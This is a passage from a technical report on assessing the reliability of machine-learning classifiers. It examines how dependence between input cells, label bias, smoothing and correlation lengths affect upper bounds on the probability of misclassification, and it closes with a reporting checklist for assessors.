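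Several other papers are weaker evidence than they first appear, because their methods look for clusters and set aside the remaining errors. *VISLIX* (2025) finds dense groups of errors made by object detectors, such as those at airports, but excludes isolated failures as noise, so an assessor cannot use it to estimate what share of errors belongs to a group. *CAFD* (2026) describes earlier work in which Aghababaeyan and colleagues clustered misclassified inputs and found that the errors within a cluster had the same root cause. That finding supports counting such errors as one fault, but this work also started by clustering the errors.

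An assessor who knows where one classifier fails should not assume that a replacement fails in the same places. *HiBug2* (2025) lists weak groups of images, each defined by a combination of three attributes, and finds 1,086 for one classifier and 499 and 384 for two others. The worst tenth of the groups overlapped by only 31% across the three classifiers.

Most of the known mistakes in the running example lie near the class boundary, so there is no need to argue from other networks. The example resembles the case of the 1,000 boundary cells much more than the case in which the errors cancel.

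### Biases that all cells inherit

Some of the method's assumptions bias every cell's estimate in the same direction, whatever the dataset. Accounting for correlation between cells would increase the variance but not correct this bias, because correlation describes errors that could go either way in another dataset. If every cell's failure probability is estimated at half its true value, the estimated pmi is also half its true value, however many cells there are.

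Smoothing causes one such bias. A kernel density estimate lowers the profile's peaks and raises its troughs. For a normal profile in two dimensions, a bandwidth of a third of the standard deviation lowers the estimated density at the peak by 10%. When failures lie where demands are densest, as in the running example, this makes the estimated pmi too low. The bootstrap does not reveal the bias if it smooths every resampled dataset with the same bandwidth.

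Assuming that inputs are uniformly distributed within a cell matters little for the two-dimensional data but a lot for images. Dong and colleagues conjecture that inputs within a cell differ only by noise, which a uniform distribution can represent. They add that a safety case has to justify this, and that real variation could follow another pattern, such as changes in lighting.

Tests that change each colour value independently can miss the effect of a change in lighting. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and the tests change each one by up to 0.1. These changes average out, so the mean brightness of the image typically moves by only about 0.001. A passing cloud could change all the values together by 0.05. The new image would be well inside the region, but random tests will almost never produce one like it. If the classifier is sensitive to brightness, the estimated failure probability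 of every region is wrong for the same reason.

The estimates for all the image regions also come from the same rare-event sampler with the same settings. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, the average estimate from standard splitting was 2.4 times too high. If the settings instead made the sampler underestimate by a similar factor, the whole pmi would be too low by that factor, and testing more regions would make the wrong figure look more stable without correcting it.

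The image decoder is the last shared component. The tests add noise to the rebuilt images, not to the originals. In the underwater study by Dong and colleagues, the rebuilt images keep the essential features of the objects but have blurred backgrounds. If murky or cluttered backgrounds cause many of the classifier's mistakes, the tests leave out part of the difficulty and could underestimate failures. They could also overestimate failures, because a classifier trained on sharp images may do badly on blurred ones. This might partly explain why the estimated pmi of the normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier is so far above its test error. Testing the same classifier on the rebuilt images without added noise would separate the decoder's effect from that of the noise.

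### Letting the classifier label its own cells

Majority voting in empty cells is the shared bias most likely to have affected the results for the two-dimensional datasets. With two classes, if the classifier mislabels a share $p$ of an empty cell, the procedure records a failure probability of

$$\min(p,\ 1-p)$$

With $p=0.7$, for example, the recorded value is 0.3. With $p=1$, both the recorded value and its estimated variance are zero, and more tests only repeat the same wrong answer. Zhao's recent paper says more generally that errors in judging outcomes "can create false precision".

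With more than two classes, the recorded value can be higher than one half, but it still never exceeds the true value, because the correct label's share of the answers cannot be larger than the winning label's.

When the classifier is wrong over a region wider than a cell, as in the earlier example of a misplaced boundary, the results omit failures there. Neighbouring empty cells inside the region all get the wrong label, so clustering matters for the labels as well as the weights.

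Labels from the dataset correct only a few cells. If the running example had 1,000 labelled points, at most 1,000 of its 62,500 cells could contain one, and more than 98% of the cell labels would come from voting. Even the cells with labelled points may reveal few errors, since Zhao and colleagues describe the plotted data as the training set. In the running example, the classifier's error is 0.0005 on its training data and 0.0180 on held-out points. If the labelled points are training data, nearly all the cell labels will agree with the classifier, which either learned them in training or supplied them by voting.

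This could explain why the test errors lie above the published bounds. The table shows how many cells the classifier would have to get completely wrong if the test error is the true pmi and the missing failures lie in cells with the same average density as the recorded ones. It also shows how far a straight boundary across the square would have to be out of place to produce that many wrong cells.

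| Dataset | Test error minus estimated pmi | Cells wrong throughout | Share of all cells | Equivalent shift of the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1 (sparse) | 0.0717 | About 4,350 | 7% | 0.070 |
| Running example | 0.0131 | About 500 | 0.8% | 0.008 |
| DS-2 (dense) | 0.0027 | About 600 | 0.24% | 0.0024 |

These shifts are believable. In the running example, the boundary would have to be off by only two cells. The gap is also largest for the sparse dataset and smallest for the dense one, as we would expect if a classifier with fewer training points places its boundary less accurately. Dong and colleagues noticed the agreement on DS-2 and attributed it to the richer data, but did not connect it to the labels.

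Errors in the weights are a less likely explanation for gaps of this size. To raise the estimate for the running example to 0.0180, the true density where the classifier fails would have to average about 6 instead of the estimated 1.64, on a scale where a flat profile has density 1. For DS-1, the average would have to be nearly 10 instead of 1.03. Profiles with such sharp ridges along the boundary are possible, but Zhao and colleagues chose the bandwidth by cross-validation, which would probably have picked a much smaller bandwidth for such a profile.

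Voting cannot explain the gap on MNIST, because the sampled regions there surround images with known labels. Double counting the profile is the better explanation.

Nobody has published a direct check for the synthetic datasets, although it would need no new data. The assessor takes each held-out point that the classifier mislabels and looks at the classifier's other answers in the same cell. Suppose the running example had 1,000 held-out points and 18 errors. If voting explains the gap, at least about 13 of the 18 should lie in cells where the wrong label won. If the weights explain it, nearly all 18 should lie in cells where the correct label won and the tests recorded some failures.

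## Recompute the bound when cells are dependent

An assessor can account for the random errors that cells share by calculating the uncertainty of the whole sum instead of adding up each cell's variance. Biases, such as those from wrong labels, need a separate allowance.

### Resample the data and repeat the whole sum

The cheapest remedy extends the bootstrap that Dong and colleagues suggest for the density. Instead of reducing the refitted densities to one variance at each point, the assessor carries every one of them through to a pmi:

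1. Draw $n$ data points with replacement from the original $n$.
2. Refit the density, recalculate all the cell weights and rescale them to sum to one.
3. Multiply the weights by the cell failure probabilities and add up the products.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times. The variance of the resulting pmis is the part that comes from the weights.
5. Add the part that comes from the cell tests, $\sum_i \mathrm{Op}_i^2\,\mathbb{V}[\lambda_i]$, and put the total into the normal bound.

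The bandwidth should stay the same throughout, because the copied points in a resample would mislead cross-validation just as nearly identical frames do.

This keeps the covariances, because a point that appears three times in a resample raises the weights of all the cells around it in the same repetition, and the sum registers these changes together. The algebra is short if we hold the cell failure probabilities fixed and leave out the rescaling. With cell centres $x_i$ and cell area $v$,

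$$\hat\lambda=\sum_i \lambda_i\,\frac{v}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}K_h(x_i-X_j)=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}g(X_j),\qquad g(X)=v\sum_i\lambda_i\,K_h(x_i-X)$$

Here $g(X_j)$ is the average failure probability around the data point $X_j$, weighted by the shape of the bump. The estimated pmi is therefore the mean of $g(X_j)$ over the data points, and if the points are independent, its variance is $\mathbb{V}[g(X)]/n$. This variance does not depend on the number of cells, so a finer partition no longer makes the estimate look more certain.

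For the earlier example of 1,000 boundary cells, with a straight boundary, a flat profile and 440 data points, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.00013 for the pmi. That agrees with the earlier figure for an average correlation of 0.3, but the assessor did not have to estimate any correlations. Assuming independence gave 0.0000076, which is 17 times smaller.

The formula also saves computing time. The assessor calculates $g$ once for each data point, which takes 27.5 million evaluations of the bump for 440 points and 62,500 cells. Each resample then only requires averaging 440 numbers.

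If the data come in groups, the assessor should resample whole groups. In the example with four cells, suppose the 1,000 recorded demands come from 20 voyages of 50 demands each. One voyage contains all 50 demands in cell D, and the other 19 all have the same mix of demands. Resampling single demands gives a standard deviation of 0.000135 for the weights' contribution to the estimate. Resampling voyages gives 0.00094, seven times as much, because cell D is missing from 36% of the resamples. When the variance from the cell tests is included, resampling voyages instead of single demands raises the 95% bound from 0.0023 to 0.0033. Even this bound is rough, because only one voyage provides information about the weight of the worst cell.

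For a language model that remembers earlier tasks, the group is the whole session. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues restrict their model to tasks that each start in a new session, because memory and tool use make outcomes depend on one another.

The same procedure works for regions around representative images. With equal weights, the estimated pmi is already an average over images, so $g(X_j)$ is the estimated failure probability of the region around image $j$, and no density estimate is needed.

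Resampling only measures how much the answer would vary with a different dataset of the same kind. It cannot reveal a wrong label that the classifier votes for in every repetition, or add conditions that nobody recorded. Cells that passed all their tests also still count as perfect, so they need an exact limit or a prior.

### Add limits that hold under any dependence

Sometimes an assessor has a separate upper limit for each cell but no idea how the errors in these limits are related. People may have labelled the cells, for example, and some of them may have worked on many cells. The assessor can then divide the permitted chance of error, $\alpha$, among the $m$ cells. Each cell gets an exact upper limit $u_i$ that fails with a probability of at most $\alpha/m$, and the bound is

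$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i u_i$$

Under any form of dependence, the chance that at least one limit fails is at most the sum of the separate chances, which is $\alpha$. If no limit fails, the pmi cannot exceed the weighted sum.

With four cells and $\alpha=0.05$, each limit needs a confidence of 98.75%.

| Cell | Weight | Failures in 1,000 tests | Exact 98.75% limit | Limit × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
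| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.0044 | 0.0022 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.0064 | 0.0019 |
| C | 0.15 | 2 | 0.0081 | 0.0012 |
| D | 0.05 | 20 | 0.0324 | 0.0016 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 23 | | 0.0069 |

The bound is more than four times the estimate of 0.0016. The allowances can differ between cells, provided the assessor fixes them before testing, but making them proportional to the weights lowers the bound only to 0.0068. The calculation assumes the weights are known. If they are uncertain, part of $\alpha$ has to cover that uncertainty.

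Other assumptions about the errors in the four cells give lower figures:

| Assumption | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| Independent, normal approximation | 0.0023 |
| Perfectly correlated, normal approximation | 0.0028 |
| Perfectly correlated, exact limits | 0.0053 |
| Any dependence, exact limits | 0.0069 |

If the cells are perfectly correlated, the standard deviation of the sum is the weighted sum of the cells' standard deviations. This raises the normal bound only from 0.0023 to 0.0028. Both figures leave out the uncertainty about cell A, which matters more here than the correlation.

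For separately drawn test points, 0.0069 is needlessly high because their errors are independent. The bound also gets looser as the number of cells grows. If one of $m$ cells passes all of its $n$ tests, its limit is about $\ln(m/\alpha)/n$. With 62,500 cells and 5,000 tests in each, the bound would be 0.0028 even if no test failed. With 1,000 cells and ten tests in each, it would be 0.63, although the exact bound for the same 10,000 independent tests is 0.0003.

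### Why perfect correlation may not be the worst case

The last bound in the table is higher than the one for perfect correlation. Perfect correlation is the worst case if the errors are jointly normal, because it gives the sum its largest variance and every upper limit rises with the variance. Under other joint distributions, it may not be the worst case.

Suppose an estimate can go wrong in two ways, each with a 4% chance of occurring, and each would add 0.01 to the true pmi. If the two are perfectly correlated, both occur together 4% of the time, so a 95% bound can ignore them. If they are independent, at least one occurs 7.8% of the time, so a 95% bound has to include an extra 0.01. The same is true if they never occur together, because one or the other then occurs 8% of the time. Perfect correlation therefore gives the lowest bound at 95% confidence. At 97% it gives the highest, because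 the bound can no longer ignore a 4% chance that both occur and has to include an extra 0.02, compared with 0.01 in the other two cases.

Banks face the same problem when they add up possible losses. They use the value at risk, a loss that they exceed only with a small stated probability. Wang and Zitikis (2018), in *Weak comonotonicity*, show that a combination of positive and negative dependence can maximise the value at risk of a sum. Roughly, this happens when all the losses are bad on the same few occasions, but the very largest ones fall on different occasions. *The upper copula capacity* (2026) describes finding the worst case for known individual distributions as difficult, and notes that most existing results concern weighted sums. Dividing $\alpha$ among the cells avoids this problem, but the resulting bound may be higher than the true worst case.

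Even when the measured correlation between cells is small, many of them may still fail together. *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (2010) calls ordinary correlation a natural measure for normally distributed risks, but argues that risk managers need to understand dependence beyond it. *Upper Comonotonicity and Risk Aggregation under Dependence Uncertainty* (De Vecchi, Nendel and Streicher, 2024) gives the example of a bank with 1,000 borrowers. Each has a 1% chance of defaulting, and the correlation between any two is just under 0.1. Those figures are compatible with a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 default together, with defaults otherwise independent.

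Until the disaster happens, the defaults on record look independent, so the bank would set its 99.9% limit at about 20. The correct limit is 1,000. Even if the bank knew the correlation and applied a variance inflation factor of 100, the normal approximation would give a limit of only about 107. At 95% confidence, the same correction would set the limit too high, at 62 when about 14 would be enough.

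A classifier could have a similar weakness, such as a camera setting that makes it fail in every cell. An assessor who corrects the variance for correlation therefore still needs evidence about such shared failures before using the result at very high confidence levels.

### Model the cells together with a Gaussian process

The next remedy takes more work, but it can use results from tested cells to judge untested ones. Shared hyperparameters, described earlier, give every pair of cells the same correlation. A Gaussian process is a prior over whole functions in which values at nearby inputs are more strongly correlated than values far apart. An assessor can put one on a score $f(x)$ and convert the score to a failure probability between 0 and 1 with the logistic function:

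$$\lambda_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-f(x_i)}},\qquad \mathrm{Cov}\bigl(f(x),f(x')\bigr)=s^2e^{-|x-x'|/\ell}$$

The correlation length $\ell$ controls how quickly the correlation fades with distance, and $s$ is the prior standard deviation at a single point. After updating the process with the test results, the assessor can calculate the variance of the weighted sum from all the pairs:

$$\mathbb{V}[\lambda]=\sum_i\sum_j w_i w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(\lambda_i,\lambda_j)$$

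It is usually easier to draw a few thousand complete functions from the updated process, calculate the pmi for each, and take the 95th percentile as the credible bound. This also avoids the normal approximation. Resampling the weights for each function accounts for uncertainty about the operational profile.

Computing power limits the number of cells. For the 62,500 cells of the running example, the covariance matrix has 3.9 billion entries and takes about 31 gigabytes. The update time also grows with the cube of the number of tested points.

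In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023), Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues used a Gaussian process to assess a neural network that finds runways in camera images. They described each landing approach by its glide slope (the angle of descent) and the distance to the runway, and a flight simulator produced the images. Their operational profile centres on a glide slope of 3 degrees and gives more weight to short distances. In 2023, this work was supplementing the certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft.

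Three rules determine which approaches to simulate next. One selects points where the Gaussian process is uncertain, another selects points along the predicted edge of a failure region, and the third samples from regions where failures are likely. In 999 simulations, the network missed the runway 571 times. Most of these misses were on unusual approaches, and after weighting, the estimated failure probability was 0.0058. Random sampling from the profile would have produced only about six failures in as many simulations.

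The final calculation applies the cell method's weighted sum to a grid of 500 × 500 points. It counts a point as a failure if the predicted failure probability is at least 0.5, and as a success otherwise. This discards the Gaussian process's uncertainty, so the 0.0058 is an estimate and not an upper bound. For comparison, six failures in 999 random demands would give an exact 95% upper limit of 0.0118.

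The method has two advantages over cells made of pixels. It needs only two dimensions, and the simulator provides the runway's position, so the correct answer does not have to come from the classifier's votes. But the simulated images have to resemble real ones. Moss and colleagues suggest flying some of the safe approaches and comparing the outputs. They also stress that the estimate depends largely on the operational profile, which flight data could make more realistic.

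On two artificial problems with known answers, the method came within 1% of the true failure probability. The same Gaussian process with evenly spread or random test points was off by 17% to 58%. In a problem with two separate failure regions and 90 tests, searching only along predicted edges gave an average error of 94%. Adding the other two rules reduced the error to 4%. Without exploration, a search can keep refining one failure region and never find the other.

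### What a wrong correlation length does

Moss and colleagues use the same correlation length, about 0.9, for all their problems, and say that it can be optimised for each one. This length is the same in every direction, so for the runway detector, one degree of glide slope would count the same as one nautical mile unless the inputs are rescaled first.

A simple example shows why the choice matters. Suppose the operating conditions form a line of length 1, the score has a prior standard deviation of 1 at every point, and the assessor wants the average score over the line. Testing gives the exact score at six evenly spaced points, including both ends.

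| Correlation length | Standard deviation of the average before the tests | After the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.08 |

If the true correlation length is 0.1, using either 0.01 or 1 makes the assessor too confident. A length of 0.01 divides the line into about a hundred nearly independent pieces whose errors cancel, much like separate priors on many cells. A length of 1 implies that six tests reveal almost everything about the untested points between them.

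The assessor can estimate the length from the test results, then repeat the calculation with half and double that value and publish the highest bound. As a further check, the assessor can leave out whole blocks of tests and predict their results. Leaving out single tests is a much weaker check, because their results are easy to predict from close neighbours. A single length may also not suit the whole input space, since failure probabilities can change abruptly at a class boundary and hardly at all elsewhere.

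### Budget for bias

None of these methods removes a bias, so the assessor has to add an allowance for it. Wrong labels are the simplest case. If mislabelled cells receive at most a share $\varepsilon$ of demands, the true pmi can exceed the calculated bound by at most $\varepsilon$.

An allowance of 1% adds 0.01 to the bound, which is twice the running example's estimate. The table below shows how the parts of a bound combine. The uncertainty in the weights comes from the example of 1,000 boundary cells, and smoothing is assumed to have lowered the density where failures occur by about a tenth.

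| Part of the bound | Amount |
|---|---|
| Estimated pmi | 0.0049 |
| Published margin | 0.000008 |
| Shared uncertainty in the weights | 0.00026 |
| Smoothing bias | 0.0005 |
| Mislabelled cells, up to 1% of demands | 0.0100 |
| Total | 0.0156 |

The total is more than three times the published bound of 0.004899, and nearly all of the increase comes from the labels. The total is still below the test error of 0.0180, so if the test set represents actual use, even 1% may be too little.

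The 1% figure needs evidence. An assessor could draw recorded demands at random, ask people to label them, and compare their answers with the labels of the cells that contain those demands. If 299 independent demands show no disagreement, mislabelled cells receive at most 1% of demands with 95% confidence. The bound on the pmi could also be wrong, so the two bounds must share the permitted 5% chance of error. If each gets 2.5%, the assessor needs 368 demands without disagreement.

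This gives the cell method less advantage over ordinary statistical testing than it seemed to have. If the classifier gets all 299 labelled demands right, they support a bound of 0.01 on the pmi without any cells. Testing more points inside each cell takes only computing time, but it cannot bring the final bound below the allowance for labels. Reducing that allowance takes about as many human labels as ordinary statistical testing. The exception is an application where the labels come from a reliable source other than the classifier or a labelling team, as with the runway simulator.

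Other biases may require multiplying the estimate instead of adding a fixed amount. If the rare-event sampler could give estimates that are only half the true values, the assessor should double the estimated pmi. Untested cells also need an allowance, up to their whole weight.

### Test the bound on new demands

A new labelled sample from operation tests the weights, the labels and the cell estimates together. Its demands must not have been used to train the classifier, fit the density or choose the cell size. The people who label the sample should not see the classifier's answers. If the demands come in groups, the effective sample size is the relevant number.

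By the earlier calculation for tests without a failure, confirming a bound $B$ at 95% confidence takes about $3/B$ independent demands:

| Bound on the pmi | Failure-free demands for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.0156 | 191 |
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.004899 | 610 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 |

A good classifier can easily fail such a test. If its true pmi is half the bound, it has only a 22% chance of finishing without an error, and at a tenth of the bound the chance is 74%. The published bound for the running example is an extreme case because it is barely above the published estimate of 0.004891. Confirming the bound at its stated confidence of 97.5% would take 752 demands without a failure, and a classifier whose true pmi equaled the estimate would pass only 2.5% of the time.

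Planning for some failures is therefore better. Up to eight failures in 1,000 new demands would still support the wider bound of 0.0156 at 95% confidence. A classifier with a pmi of 0.0049 would fail eight times or fewer in 94% of such tests, while one with a pmi of 0.018 would do so in less than 1%.

The assessor has to fix the sample size and the permitted number of failures in advance. Extending a disappointing test until the results improve makes the stated confidence too high. If developers retrain the classifier on the failures, they need a new sample, because the old one now includes training data. If the sample contradicts the cell-based bound, the assessor should publish the exact limit from the sample, which relies on fewer assumptions.

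### Reporting checklist

- **Claim:** Give the software version, the intended use, and the definitions of a demand and a failure. Say whether the figure is a confidence bound or a credible bound.
- **Data:** Give the number of data points, the number of independent groups, and the effective sample size.
- **Weights:** State how the density was fitted, what the weights summed to before rescaling, and what share of demands falls in untested cells.
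- **Labels:** Give the shares of demands in cells labelled by people, by a simulator and by the classifier's own vote.
- **Cell tests:** Give the number of tests and failures per cell, and the method used for cells without failures.
- **Dependence:** Publish the bound under independence beside the one from resampling whole groups. For a Gaussian process, add the results for half and double the correlation length.
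- **Bias:** List each allowance separately, with the evidence for it.
- **Validation:** Give the size of the new sample, the number of failures and the exact limit, even if it is higher than the cell-based bound.
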